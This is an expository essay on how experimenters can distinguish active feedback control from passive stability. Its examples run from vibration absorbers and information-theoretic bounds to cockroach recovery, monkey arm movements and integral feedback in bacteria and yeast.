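The 1 kg mass on a track from the earlier comparison of two machines has a spring of 4 newtons per metre and a damper. A force of sin 2t newtons makes it swing 0.125 metres either way. A second 1 kg mass can be attached to it as an absorber, with another spring of 4 newtons per metre and no damper. Alone, the absorber would swing at 2 radians per second, the frequency of the force. Several seconds after it is attached, the main mass is almost still and the absorber is swinging 0.25 metres either way. The absorber's spring pulls on the main mass with a force of −sin 2t newtons,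 which cancels the disturbance.

The absorber contains the oscillator that the principle requires. Let v be the velocity of the main mass, a the distance by which the absorber's spring is compressed, and b half the absorber's velocity. Newton's second law gives

da/dt = v − 2b

db/dt = 2a

and the force on the main mass is −4a. These are the equations of the oscillator in the controller above, with the velocity of the main mass in place of the error.

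The absorber meets the other conditions too. Regulation is exact and survives changes in the plant. If the main mass doubles or its own spring stiffens, it still comes to rest. The absorber also satisfies the feedback condition, because it swings on its own unless the main mass moves. Yet it has no sensor, set point or power source, so feedback in the theorem's sense is much weaker than the error feedback of a thermostat.

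Unlike the motor in the earlier tests, the absorber has no sensor reading that an experimenter could bias. If the absorber's spring measured the main mass by stretching, then the spring and damper would measure it too, and the bowl would measure the marble.

An ordinary spring is an even simpler example. Its force is proportional to displacement, and displacement is accumulated velocity, so the spring acts as an integral controller of velocity. Under a steady 2-newton load, the mass on the spring and damper settles half a metre off centre, where its velocity is exactly zero. Somebody who took zero velocity as the target would therefore find perfect regulation and an internal model in a simple spring and damper.

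Engineers also build passive internal models. *Stability and Robust Regulation of Passive Linear Systems* (2017) describes passive controllers for passive plants, including designs in which the controller's dynamics consist only of the internal model. So the presence of an internal model doesn't show that control is active. Active control doesn't require one either, since the thermostat and the proportional heater correct errors without one.

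The internal model principle can still contribute to a test when the regulated quantity is position and the load is steady. The passivity condition already implies that no linear passive device can remove the error in that case. The principle adds that any loop that does remove it must contain something that accumulates the error over time.

### Is "internal model" too loose a term?

In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, the philosopher Imran Thobani argues that the abstract theorem's definition of a model covers things that nobody would call models. Thobani is responding to people who cite the theorem as proof that intelligent behaviour requires a model of the world. For example, a guide for new robotics students cites it to show that learning the best policy involves learning a model.

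Thobani's first counterexample is a bicycle with a suspension spring, riding over ground that gradually levels out. The ground is the environment, the spring is the controller and the frame is the plant. Regulation is perfect when the bicycle is level. Thobani supposes that each height of the ground gives the spring a different length, so the spring's states copy the ground's. But the rider can't use the spring to predict the ground ahead, because the spring's length changes only when the ground changes it.

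The physics of this example is doubtful. On level ground, a suspension spring carries the same weight on a hill as in a valley, so it should be the same length in both. The example would work better if something held the frame at a fixed height. The vibration absorber illustrates a similar point without this problem.

One response is to require that the environment have no causal effect on the controller while regulation is perfect. This would exclude the bicycle spring but not the absorber. If somebody clamped the main mass in place once it was still and switched off the force, the absorber would keep swinging in the force's rhythm.

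Thobani has another counterexample that meets this requirement, a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. A high first wave throws the rock far up the beach, and a low one drags it down to the seabed. No later wave moves it. The rock also decays radioactively at a steady rate, which serves as a clock. The rock's location shows which kind of wave came first, and the clock shows how many waves have come since. The rock's states can therefore be sorted into two groups, one for times when the wave is high and the other for times when it is low. These groups alternate exactly as the waves do, so by the theorem's definition the rock models the waves.

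Thobani objects that nobody could use this model without an independent way to tell which group the rock is in. A clock that never repeats has infinitely many states, so a complete list would be infinitely long. The objection is less convincing for waves that alternate, because a short rule about odd and even counts would replace the list. But whoever wrote that rule would already have to know that the waves alternate. The rule would contain that knowledge, and the rock would supply only a count and a starting point.

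Thobani proposes that a model must make predictions that an agent or controller can use, and that its match with the world must help to explain success at some task. This excludes the rock, which has no task. The absorber is a less clear case. It meets the second condition, because the match between its swing and the disturbing force fully explains why the main mass stays still. Whether it meets the first depends on what counts as using a prediction. If only agents can use predictions, we would have to establish that something is an agent before we could cite its model as evidence that it is one. Thobani avoids this by letting controllers count as users, but that leaves open whether the absorber is a controller.

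Defenders of the principle have two replies. They can accept the loose definition and ask how trivial each model is. Virgo and colleagues do this with their own theorem, suggesting that a model becomes less trivial as a system becomes more "intertwined" with its environment. Or they can go back to the linear theory, which defines "internal model" much more strictly. For González and Antsaklis, a controller has an internal model if it can itself produce the disturbance's pattern, such as a constant or a sine wave of a particular frequency. An engineer can check this by disconnecting the controller and seeing what it does. The rock would fail this test, since neither its location nor its decay goes up and down with the waves.

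The absorber would pass, because it swings at the right frequency when disconnected. One could exclude it by requiring a separate part to read the model and act on it. In the electronic oscillator, a is a signal that goes to an amplifier, and an engineer could change the factor of 20, or send the signal somewhere else, without changing how the oscillator runs when the error is zero. In the absorber, the compression of the spring can't be separated from the force on the main mass. Both devices contain the same model, so this requirement distinguishes them only by whether a signal controls the action.

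## Can the flow of information separate control from passive settling?

Information theory provides a measure of the signal that distinguishes the electronic oscillator from the vibration absorber. With one natural choice of plant and controller, the measure is zero for the marble and positive for the thermostat. Another choice can reverse this result, because a spring's pull also carries information about the mass.

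### Mutual information

*Mutual information*, as *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) explains, is the amount by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;C) = H(X) − H(X|C)

Here H(X) is the entropy of X, the same measure as in the good regulator theorem, and H(X|C) is the average entropy of X that remains once C is known.

Suppose a room is equally likely to be cold or warm, so its entropy is one bit. A thermometer that is always right removes all the uncertainty and so provides one bit of information, while a coin toss provides none. If the thermometer is wrong 10 per cent of the time, each reading leaves a 10 per cent chance that the opposite is true. The remaining entropy is 0.47 bits, so the thermometer provides about 0.53 bits.

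### The Touchette-Lloyd theorem

In 2000, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on what a controller can do with such information. Let X be the state of the plant before the controller acts, X′ its state afterwards, and C the state of the controller. In open-loop control, C is independent of X. The theorem is

H(X) − H(X′) ≤ best open-loop reduction + I(X;C)

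Each bit of information about the plant can therefore remove at most one bit of entropy beyond what open-loop action could remove.

The simplest example is a plant whose state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a controller that should bring it to 0. If the controller can set the state to 0, it can do so every time and remove the whole bit of entropy without sensing anything. A bowl does the same on a larger scale by bringing marbles from many starting positions to one resting place. The lost entropy goes into the surroundings, in the marble's case as heat from friction.

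Suppose the controller can only flip the state or leave it alone. Without a sensor, either choice leaves 0 and 1 equally likely, so the controller removes no entropy. With a perfect sensor, it flips every 1, leaves every 0 and removes one bit. With a sensor that is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the state ends at 1 in a tenth of cases. The entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47, a reduction of 0.53 bits, which equals the information the sensor provides.

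A later proof, by Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), treats a feedback controller as a collection of open-loop ones:

1. Consider only the occasions when the sensor gives one particular reading. The controller acts in the same way on all of them, so on those occasions it is an open-loop controller.
2. On those occasions it can remove no more entropy than the best open-loop action could remove from some starting distribution.
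3. Averaged over all the readings, the entropy left in the plant is therefore at least H(X|C) minus that best reduction.
4. Somebody who doesn't know the reading is at least as uncertain about the final state, so H(X′) is no smaller than this.
5. Subtracting from H(X) gives the theorem, because H(X) − H(X|C) is the mutual information.

The "best open-loop reduction" in step 2 is the maximum over all possible starting distributions, not just the reduction for the actual one. Suppose a bead is equally likely to be in any of four slots, an entropy of two bits. Lever A moves a bead from slot 1 or 2 into slot 1, and leaves a bead in slot 3 or 4 where it is. Lever B moves a bead from slot 3 or 4 into slot 1, but moves one from slot 1 to 3 and one from slot 2 to 4. Either lever removes half a bit when used blindly. A controller that learns only which pair of slots contains the bead can always bring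 it to slot 1, removing two bits. One bit of information therefore improves the result by 1.5 bits. The theorem still holds, because lever A could remove a whole bit if the bead were equally likely to start in slot 1 or 2. If a controller beats every blind action, an experimenter can conclude that it has some information, but needs the larger open-loop figure to say how much.

Suppose a thermostat is set to 20 degrees in a room whose temperature is equally likely to be anywhere between 16 and 24 degrees, and its thermometer shows only which one-degree band the temperature is in. The reading narrows the range from eight degrees to one, which is three halvings, or three bits. If a heater or cooler then corrects the indicated error, the temperature ends up between 19.5 and 20.5 degrees, and its entropy has fallen by three bits. Shifting the temperature by a fixed amount, whatever the reading,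 would move the eight-degree range without narrowing it.

A controller can also waste information. If the thermometer's random errors vary as widely as the temperature itself, correcting the full measured deviation achieves nothing, because it replaces the room's variation with the thermometer's. Touchette and Lloyd show that when the errors and temperatures follow bell curves, correcting half the measured deviation works best. This removes half a bit of entropy, which equals all the information the thermometer provides.

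### What a fall in entropy reveals

*Proof Explained*, an online guide to the theorem, interprets it as a way to infer a system's structure from its behaviour. If a system reduces entropy by more than any open-loop action could, it must have information about the plant. But a system can have this information without exceeding the open-loop limit. The room with the constant heater returned to 20 degrees after somebody closed the window, so a thermostat that faces only brief disturbances may do no better than constant heating, in which case the entropy reduction would not show that it has a sensor.

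The inference is most useful when the plant is unstable. Touchette and Lloyd apply the theorem to the rule

next x = r·x·(1 − x)

With r = 3.7825, x has a fixed point at about 0.7355, but any nearby value moves away from it. Each step multiplies a small deviation by about 1.78, so a controller that can only make small changes to r needs at least log₂ 1.78, or about 0.83, bits of information per step to stop the deviation from growing. In a simulation, a controller that measured x and adjusted r held x near this point from step 50 to step 150. Once the controller was off, x began to wander again.

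Here the plant has no passive attractor that could be mistaken for control, so if x stays in place, that is good evidence that something is using information about x to keep it there. This assumes that the experimenter has listed all the possible actions. If hidden springs were holding a broom upright, for example, an observer would be wrong to infer a sensor.

### Where does the controller begin?

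The springs raise the problem of deciding what counts as the controller. For the marble, a natural choice is the bowl. Its shape never changes, and a quantity with only one possible value carries no information, so the mutual information I(X;C) is zero. The thermostat's switch has two positions and tends to be on when the room is cold, so its mutual information with the temperature is positive.

But if the experimenter instead treats the bowl's push on the marble as the controller's state, that push also has positive mutual information with the marble's position. By this measure, a spring has at least as much information about the mass as the sensor in the motor-driven machine does.

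Moving the boundary can also hide a real controller. If somebody puts the one-bit sensor and the flipping mechanism into a sealed box, the box turns both 0 and 1 into 0, so from the outside it is a "set to 0" device, which needs no information. Likewise, an experimenter who counts the thermostat as part of the plant finds a room that settles near 20 degrees and no controller.

Even with a fixed boundary, mutual information doesn't show that anything is being sensed. Once the four-position wheel from the previous section is in step with the day, its position gives two bits of information about the time, even if the heater's thermometer fails. An open-loop heater also becomes correlated with a room by warming it. For controllers that act continuously, Touchette and Lloyd therefore count only information that the controller's own history doesn't provide.

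*Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) adds that two things can share mutual information because a third influences both. It recommends intervening on one side of the boundary between an agent and its environment and measuring how reliably the change reaches the other side. This test would rule out the wheel with the broken thermometer, because cooling the room would no longer affect the wheel. It would not rule out the spring, because moving the mass always changes the spring's length, so passing is at most a necessary condition for adaptive regulation, as the title implies.

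### Scrambling the connection

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, propose a test of whether a system depends on its information about its environment. An experimenter scrambles the correlation between the system and its environment, changes nothing else, and checks whether the system survives as well as before. They call the information that affects survival *semantic*, meaning that it matters to the system.

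The experimenter needs a measure of survival, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert call a viability function. They mostly use the negative of the system's entropy, because a living body has far fewer possible arrangements than a dead one. Another option is the probability of remaining in a chosen set of states, such as those in which a bacterium is alive.

If somebody swapped rocks between fields, the moved rocks would be no more likely to crumble within a year than if they had stayed, so their correlations with their fields do nothing to preserve them. Hurricanes give the same result over an hour, provided that each new location also has a warm ocean and cool air. A hurricane needs a supply of energy but not information about where it is. Birds that have hidden food, however, are more likely to starve if somebody moves them to a random forest. The test therefore distinguishes a need for energy from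 a need for information, which Heylighen's definition of a goal as a far-from-equilibrium attractor does not.

The birds depend on stored information, but a bacterium seeking food depends on information it keeps acquiring. For the bacterium, the experimenter leaves the starting conditions alone and scrambles its response at every step. It still moves as a bacterium in its state might, but its movements no longer depend on where the food is. The relevant quantity is *transfer entropy*, which measures how much the environment's present state improves a prediction of the system's next state, beyond what the system's own present state already allows.

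Partial scrambling shows how much of the information matters. In one of Kolchinsky and Wolpert's examples, food is in one of five places in a row, and an agent in the middle starts with exact information about which one (2.32 bits). The agent can eat as soon as it is within one place of the food, so it doesn't need to tell the three middle places apart, and only 1.37 bits affect its survival. Information can also do harm, as when an agent moves away from the food and scrambling its information helps it survive.

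Brand, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Information in MC*, tried the test on a simulated bacterium moving on a grid of 100 squares. The bacterium counts the pieces of food around it, up to nine. It moves straight ahead unless the count falls or is zero, when it moves at random. It starves after 20 steps without food. Brand and colleagues capped the count at various levels and ran the simulation 20,000 times. Caps of 0 to 3 clearly reduced survival, but caps of 4 to 8 barely reduced it.

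A bacterium with a cap of zero sensed nothing, yet it survived better than one fixed in place, because moving at random sometimes led it to food. This is the equivalent of open-loop control. It also shows that the intervention changed more than the information, since a cap of zero made the bacterium move at random all the time. Playing back readings from another bacterium would be a cleaner test, because it would keep a more normal mixture of straight and random movement. (Freezing the observations of a trained robot is a practical relative of this test.)

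Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, added noise to the sensor that a simulated forager uses to steer towards food. They ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 noise levels. The forager's average lifetime hardly changed until the noise reached a threshold, then dropped sharply. A forager can collect food from a short distance away, so a slightly wrong heading does no harm. The review *The Physics of Life* (2025) discusses a proposed experiment of this kind in a flow reactor, a vessel that chemicals continually pass through.

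The test gives sensible results for rocks and bacteria, but it does not separate passive stability from error correction. A boat floating on waves would soon be under water if somebody replaced the water's push at each moment with its push at some other time. The boat's survival depends on the correlation between its height and the water's, although floating involves no sensor. A household thermostat gives the opposite result. With a scrambled thermometer, it would let the room freeze or overheat, but the thermostat itself would probably last just as long.

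One way to handle the thermostat is to change what counts as success. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) extends the definition to information that a system needs to achieve a goal. If the goal is to keep a room near 20 degrees, the thermostat passes. But then the experimenter supplies the goal, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert wanted to avoid. They discuss a similar device, an artificial pancreas that measures a person's blood glucose and delivers insulin. The person's survival depends on information flowing from the body to the device, so an experimenter who treats the person as the system would have to scramble that flow.

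*Bridging the Gap* (2025), a workshop paper, attributes goals to systems that use information about their environment in control architectures that keep them going. This might exclude the boat, but only if we can already recognise a control architecture. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's test doesn't require dividing a system into sensors and the parts that act, which they consider an advantage. The test is widely applicable as a result, but it lacks the distinction that would separate the boat from the thermostat.

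The result also depends on the time allowed, the starting conditions and the boundary between system and environment. For example, a bird moved away from its hidden food would not starve within an hour. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest choosing these factors to maximize semantic information, and treating a system as more of an autonomous agent the larger that maximum is. They leave the question of how well this would identify agents to future work.

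### Would the system have acted differently?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) set a more demanding condition in *Discovering Agents*. A system is an agent if its policy, the rule by which it chooses its actions, would have been different had those actions affected the world differently.

The main example is a mouse on the middle square of three. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intends only 75 per cent of the time and slips the other way otherwise. It gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time if it tries to go right, and 30 per cent if it tries to go left. If an experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left, or makes the ice so slippery that the mouse usually goes the wrong way, a mouse that has learned of the change will try to go left.

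To show that the mouse acts for the sake of the cheese, the experimenter also makes the mouse's choice irrelevant, for example by moving the mouse to a random square whatever it does. Moving the cheese should then no longer change the mouse's policy. If it still did, something other than the effects of the mouse's actions would be causing the change. Kenton and colleagues turn these comparisons into an algorithm that labels some variables as decisions and others as the outcomes that the decisions serve.

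They contrast the mouse with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock would be the same size even if the pipe were wider. The marble also fails, because it would still roll downhill if the bowl were turned upside down and rolling downhill took it away from the centre.

The thermostat fails for the same reason. If somebody replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, and the room gets colder. Kenton and colleagues point out that the designers would have built the thermostat differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent by their definition. They treat a trained AI policy similarly. A policy that no longer changes after training generally won't adapt to such a change, but the training process would have produced a different policy if the change had been made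 beforehand.

Including the designer doesn't separate the thermostat from the marble either, because a craftsman who wanted marbles to gather in the middle would have made a dome instead of a bowl if marbles rolled uphill. The test detects whether something adapts the way it corrects errors, rather than whether it corrects them. A thermostat that briefly ran the heater, measured whether the room warmed or cooled, and reversed its own rule if necessary would seem to pass without its designer.

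*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the algorithm can find an agent in one model but not in an essentially identical one, depending on whether the modeller has included separate variables for the rules that connect actions to outcomes. The paper proposes measuring goal-directedness by degree instead. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their labels depend on which variables the model includes. For instance, if a model of the mouse left out the cheese, the algorithm could label the mouse's position as its goal.

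### What an experimenter needs

The tests require different kinds of access, and the differences matter more in practice than the mathematics.

| Test | What the experimenter must know | What the experimenter must be able to change | Marble in a bowl | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy bound (Touchette and Lloyd) | The boundary between plant and controller, and the best that open-loop action could do | The plant's starting state | Zero information if the controller's state is the bowl's shape | Positive information if the thermostat is the controller |
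| Scrambling (Kolchinsky and Wolpert) | The boundary between system and environment, the time allowed, and what counts as survival | The connection between environment and system, leaving both otherwise intact | Marble survives | Thermostat survives, but room temperature suffers |
| Change of policy (Kenton and colleagues) | Which variables could be actions and outcomes | How actions affect outcomes, in a way the system can learn about | Policy stays the same | Policy stays the same, unless the designer is included |

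The entropy bound needs the least interference, since an experimenter can start the plant in different states and record where it ends up. But it also needs a complete list of open-loop actions, which is hard to obtain for anything the experimenter didn't build. The policy test needs the most interference, because the experimenter must change what the system's actions do and give it time to learn. The guarantee that the algorithm labels everything correctly also assumes that any agent responds optimally, so the test could mistake a clumsy or slow learner for a passive object.

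Scrambling comes closest to separating the marble from the thermostat, if the experimenter measures success by the regulated quantity, such as the room's temperature, rather than by survival, and scrambles a signal without changing the physical forces. The spring has no separate signal to scramble. With these changes, the test becomes a more general version of biasing the motor's position sensor, with the advantage that adding noise gradually shows how many bits the correction needs.

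## How do experiments on living bodies tell correction from passive stability?

An experimenter has to find a signal before scrambling or biasing it. This is harder in an animal, which has thousands of nerve fibres, than in a machine with a labelled sensor line. An animal's muscles and tendons are also springy enough to push a limb back into place without any signal. Psychologists and biologists have found several ways around these difficulties, with varying success.

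### Powers's test for the controlled variable

Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, set out a procedure for finding which variables an organism controls. The experimenter guesses a variable, predicts how a disturbance would change it if nothing resisted, and then applies the disturbance. If the variable changes as predicted, the guess was wrong. If it changes much less, the organism may be controlling it. The experimenter must then check that the organism senses the variable and that blocking that sense ends the resistance.

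In *You Say You Had a Revolution*, Marken (2009) imagines applying the procedure to a beaver building a dam. One guess is that the beaver controls the noise of running water. Playing the noise through a loudspeaker changes what the beaver hears without changing the flow. If the beaver piles material around the loudspeaker until the noise stops, the result is consistent with the guess. Nobody had done this test systematically when Marken wrote.

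Testing with one disturbance is rarely enough to identify what an animal is controlling. Baseball fielders seem to run so that the ball traces a straight line across their view, but dogs chasing Frisbees, whose flight is less regular, did not keep the line straight. In *Doing Research on Purpose*, Marken (2008) concludes that the straight line was a side effect of controlling something else, probably the ball's vertical speed in the visual field and its sideways displacement.

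A marble in a bowl can pass the first steps. If the experimenter predicts that a gentle, steady push will send the marble rolling away, as it would on a flat table, the marble moves much less than predicted. A critic would say the prediction should have included the bowl, in which case the marble moves exactly as predicted and nothing is controlling it. This is obvious for a marble, but nobody knows in advance how much of an animal's resistance comes from stiff muscles and joints. The marble clearly fails only at the last step, where the experimenter blocks a sense, because it has none.

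Powers's own experiments show why that step is needed. A practised volunteer used a lever to keep a bar of light level with a row of dots, while a computer added a slowly varying random disturbance. The volunteer could detect the disturbance only through its effect on the bar. In one-minute runs, the bar typically strayed by about 2 per cent of its full range, and the lever's movements were almost a mirror image of the disturbance. The correlation between lever and disturbance was normally above 0.99 in magnitude, where 1 means that two quantities vary in exact proportion. The correlation between lever and bar was normally below 0.1 in magnitude. Marken reports 0.991 and 0.03 for the same two correlations in a similar task.

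The pull of a stiff spring holding a real bar would also mirror the disturbance, but it would correlate perfectly with the bar's displacement because it is proportional to it. The volunteers behaved more like an integral controller, whose output is proportional to the running total of the error. Over a long run, that total has almost no correlation with the fluctuating error itself. This rules out a simple spring, but not every passive device. The drag on a bar sunk in thick syrup would also mirror the disturbance and have almost no correlation with the bar's position.

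The deciding evidence came from a display with four bars, each with its own disturbance. The lever moved all four at once, two in one direction and two in the other. Volunteers chose one bar and held it steady while the others drifted. Powers could identify the chosen bar by comparing how much each one moved with how much it would have moved if the lever and the disturbance had been unrelated. Covering the chosen bar with cardboard ended the control, while covering the others had no effect. Passive resistance, such as that of syrup, would hold a bar just as well whether or not the volunteer could see it.

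Changing the target was easy too. Powers could ask volunteers to hold the bar somewhere else, and they resisted disturbances equally well there. Volunteers could also choose more abstract targets, such as keeping two bars level with each other while both drifted. The apparatus was the same throughout, so the choice of target had to come from the volunteer. An experimenter working with other animals can't give such instructions or set the target directly.

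### Cockroaches and the speed of reflexes

Nobody can block an insect's sense of its own legs in the middle of a run, but the timing of its recovery can also help distinguish correction from passive stability. A signal takes time to travel from a sensor through the nervous system to a muscle, whereas a compressed spring pushes back at once. A recovery that begins before any signal could have reached the muscle must therefore be mechanical.

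Two biologists at Berkeley tried this on the death-head cockroach, which weighs less than 3 grams. They bolted a tiny cannon to the insect's back and loaded it with black powder and a steel ball. Firing the cannon to one side as the cockroach ran gave it a sideways push equal to about 85 per cent of its forward momentum. Its sideways speed rose to nearly ten times the normal maximum. High-speed video showed that this speed began to fall after an average of 13 milliseconds. It returned to normal in nine of the eleven trials, after an average of 27 milliseconds, and in five of them the insect recovered before taking another step.

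The American cockroach is smaller and quicker than the death-head cockroach, and its fastest known reflex takes 14 milliseconds from stimulus to movement. Others take between 17 and 55. The death-head cockroach's muscles need almost 10 milliseconds to begin pulling after a nerve stimulates them. Adding the 6.5 milliseconds that a signal takes to reach the muscles in the quicker species gives a delay of about 16.5 milliseconds before the muscles begin to pull. A reflex would probably also have made the insect overshoot, because its muscles take about 36 milliseconds to reach full force and even longer to relax, but the biologists saw no large overshoot.

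However, the margin is small. The 13 milliseconds had a standard deviation of 5, and some sensors in a cockroach's legs respond within about 6 milliseconds. The timing therefore supports the view that springy legs start the recovery, but it does not rule out a contribution from unusually fast reflexes.

Recording muscle activity gives more direct evidence, because a reflex has to change the signals that muscles receive. *How roaches run on rough terrian* (2015) describes cockroaches running over obstacles up to three times the height of their hips. The researchers detected no change in the activation of key control muscles or in the precise coordination of the limbs. Larger obstacles did change the activation. On the lower obstacles, small changes or changes in other muscles could have escaped notice, but the contrast suggests that the same animal relies on mechanics for modest disturbances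 and on its nervous system for severe ones.

Even when mechanics does the stabilising, the cockroach is closer to the open-loop heater, which used energy but measured nothing, than to a marble. Its muscles use energy and receive a regular rhythm of signals that need not depend on how far the body has strayed.

### Muscles as springs with movable anchors

People move their arms slowly enough for reflexes to act during the movement, so timing alone is less useful for telling correction from passive stability. According to the *equilibrium-point hypothesis*, which Anatol Feldman proposed in the 1960s, the muscles on either side of a joint behave like opposing springs. The brain moves the arm by changing the lengths at which the muscles begin to pull, and the joint goes to the angle where the pulls balance. This resembles the earlier machine, whose motor moved a spring's anchor without measuring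 the mass.

In Feldman's version, though, some of the springiness comes from the stretch reflex. Sensors in a muscle detect that it has lengthened, and the spinal cord makes it contract, so the "spring" includes feedback. Emilio Bizzi's group at MIT tested a version in which the muscles' own mechanical properties are enough.

In the late 1970s, Bizzi and Andres Polit trained monkeys to point a forearm at lights without seeing the arm. On some trials, a motor briefly pushed the forearm away just before it began to move. The monkeys still reached the target, even after surgeons had cut the sensory nerves from the arm. In a later experiment on monkeys without sensation in the arm, a motor carried the forearm straight to the target early in the movement and then released it. The arm swung back towards its starting point before approaching the target again, as though the resting position set by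 its muscles was still moving towards the target.

The arm still resisted disturbances after the monkeys lost sensation in it, so by Powers's criterion these monkeys were not correcting a sensed error in its position. But the springs alone could not compensate when the experimenters changed the monkey's posture relative to the apparatus. Monkeys without sensation missed, while intact monkeys still pointed accurately.

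An experiment in a rotating room provided evidence against the simplest form of the hypothesis. In 1994, James Lackner and Paul DiZio seated people at the centre of a room turning ten times a minute and had them reach for targets without seeing their arms. The rotation pushes a moving arm sideways, but the push disappears when the arm stops. If muscles acted like springs with unchanged anchors, they should therefore bring the hand to the right place by a curved path. The first reaches did curve, but they ended in the wrong place. People became accurate with practice, then missed in the opposite direction once the room had stopped.

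Feldman and others replied that the strange forces might have led people to change their commands, which the hypothesis permits. This could be true, but then the experiment can't refute the hypothesis unless someone can measure the commands independently. Hiroaki Gomi and Mitsuo Kawato tried to do this in 1996. They gave the moving hand small pushes, estimated its stiffness and calculated where the equilibrium point must have been. The calculated path was more complicated than the hand's actual path, which undermines the idea that the brain only has to move the equilibrium point smoothly to the target. Defenders answered that the calculation used too simple a model of muscle, and that a more realistic model could reproduce the measurements with simple commands.

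The main rival account is *optimal feedback control*, which Emanuel Todorov and Michael Jordan applied to movement in 2002. On this view, the brain continuously estimates the state of the body and chooses commands that balance accuracy against effort. It should correct a deviation only as far as the deviation interferes with the task, whereas a spring with a fixed anchor resists every deviation, relevant to the task or not.

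Some experiments test this without pushing the arm. A person reaches for a target with their hand hidden from view, watching a marker that shows the hand's position, and a computer shifts the marker slightly during the movement. This serves the same purpose as biasing the position sensor on the motor-driven mass. The shift puts no force on the arm, so the arm's springiness can't explain why the hand changes course within about a fifth of a second. In 2011, David Knill and colleagues reported that people corrected these shifts less when the target was elongated in the direction of the shift, so that the hand would hit it anyway, which shows that the strength of the correction depends on the task.

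These results establish that people correct sensed errors when they reach, but they don't rule out that muscles also act as springs. Only stiffness can resist a sudden push during the first few hundredths of a second, and the monkey experiments show how much it can do without sensation.

### Integral control in a bacterium

The bacterium *E. coli* swims in a straight line for about a second, tumbles briefly, then sets off in a random direction. When the concentration of an attractive chemical rises, it tumbles less often, so it tends to keep going towards food. Over the next few minutes, the tumbling rate returns to its earlier value even if the concentration stays high, which biologists call *exact adaptation*. The sustained change acts as a steady load, so this return is more informative than recovery from a brief disturbance.

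biocircuits' *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway* explains how the return could work. Receptors on the cell send a signal that causes tumbling, and the attractant makes them less active. One enzyme, CheR, attaches small chemical tags called methyl groups to the receptors, which make them more active. Another, CheB, removes the tags, but only from active receptors. If a is the amount of active receptor and m is the number of tags, then

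dm/dt = R − B·a/(K + a)

CheR adds tags at rate R. CheB removes them at a maximum rate of B, and at half that rate when the activity is K. The number of tags stops changing only when the activity, a, equals KR/(B − R). This value does not depend on the concentration of attractant, so the activity must return to it at any concentration, provided that enough receptors remain available.

For example, if R = 1, B = 3 and K = 1, the activity settles at 0.5. If an attractant cuts it to 0.2, CheB removes tags at a rate of 0.5 while CheR still adds them at a rate of 1, so tags accumulate until the activity returns to 0.5. The number of tags acts as the accumulated error in an integral controller, although no single molecule stores the value 0.5 or subtracts anything from it.

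If CheB also removed tags from inactive receptors, adaptation could be exact only if the amounts of the enzymes were matched to the particular change in concentration. Changing those amounts distinguishes the two designs. Alon, Surette and colleagues (1999) changed them and found that the steady tumbling rate and the time needed to adapt varied strongly, while the precision of the return did not. In the example above, doubling R raises the resting activity from 0.5 to 2, but the bacterium would return just as exactly to the new value.

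In *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control* (2000), Yi, Huang and colleagues showed that integral control is built into a model of this kind. They also argued that adaptation this robust requires some form of integral control, much as the internal model principle requires it to reject a constant disturbance.

But an exact return can happen without a controller. The activity of yeast's phosphate-collecting genes also adapts exactly over an intermediate range of phosphate concentrations. *Perfect adaptation achieved by transport limitations governs the inorganic phosphate response* attributes this to limits on the transporters that carry phosphate into the cell, not to a complex control network. A transporter already working at full speed carries no more phosphate when more is available outside, so the disturbance doesn't enter the cell. Ashby's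 tortoise shell also worked by keeping disturbances out. To show that a cell is correcting an error, researchers need to interfere with the feedback loop itself.

### Locating the integrator in yeast

Muzzey, Gómez-Uribe and colleagues (2009), in *A systems-level analysis of perfect adaptation in yeast osmoregulation*, did this with salt. Salty water shrinks a yeast cell by drawing water out of it. A protein called Hog1 then gathers in the nucleus and helps increase production of glycerol, which draws water back in. The researchers attached a fluorescent tag to Hog1 and watched individual cells in a chamber where they could change the liquid in less than two seconds. The cells reached their smallest volume within 20 seconds, and Hog1 reached its peak in the nucleus by 90 seconds. Both recovered after about 25 minutes, although the salt was still there.

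Hog1 returned to its original level after salt shocks of different strengths. It still did so when the researchers weakened the chain of signals that activates it, which made the response smaller. As in the bacterium, this pointed to an integrator, a process that accumulates the error. To locate it, they divided the system into four parts:

- the chain of signals from the cell membrane to Hog1
- the processes through which Hog1 promotes glycerol production
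- the responses to salt that don't depend on Hog1
- the production and accumulation of glycerol itself

Each part might or might not contain an integrator, which gave 16 possibilities. In control engineering, quantities upstream of the last integrator in a loop return exactly, while those downstream do not. The researchers used this rule to narrow the possibilities. Hog1 returned, so the chain leading to it could not contain the only integrator. The total Hog1 response over time was also proportional to the amount of salt, although the peak response levelled off in stronger shocks. These results suggested a single integrator between Hog1 and glycerol.

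Next they altered Hog1 so that a drug could break the loop by stopping Hog1 from acting on other proteins. With the drug present, salt still sent Hog1 into the nucleus, but Hog1 stayed there and the cells did not regain their volume. The cells still detected the salt but could no longer correct its effect. This also showed that the responses independent of Hog1 could not restore the cells' volume by themselves.

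Finally, they raised the salt concentration steadily for nearly 45 minutes. Under a steadily rising load, a single integrator leaves a constant error, because its output has to keep growing and grows only while there is an error. With two integrators in series, the first could hold a constant output that keeps the second's output growing, and the error could disappear. Neither Hog1 nor the cells' volume returned to normal until the salt stopped rising, so the loop contained only one effective integrator.

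The error most likely accumulates somewhere in the processes through which Hog1 promotes glycerol production. Muzzey and colleagues did not identify the reaction responsible, and several reactions working in parallel could produce the same results. They inferred this without knowing most of the chemistry, by testing cells with different salt shocks, a rising load and a broken feedback loop. A single salt shock would have shown only that the cells adapt, not how.

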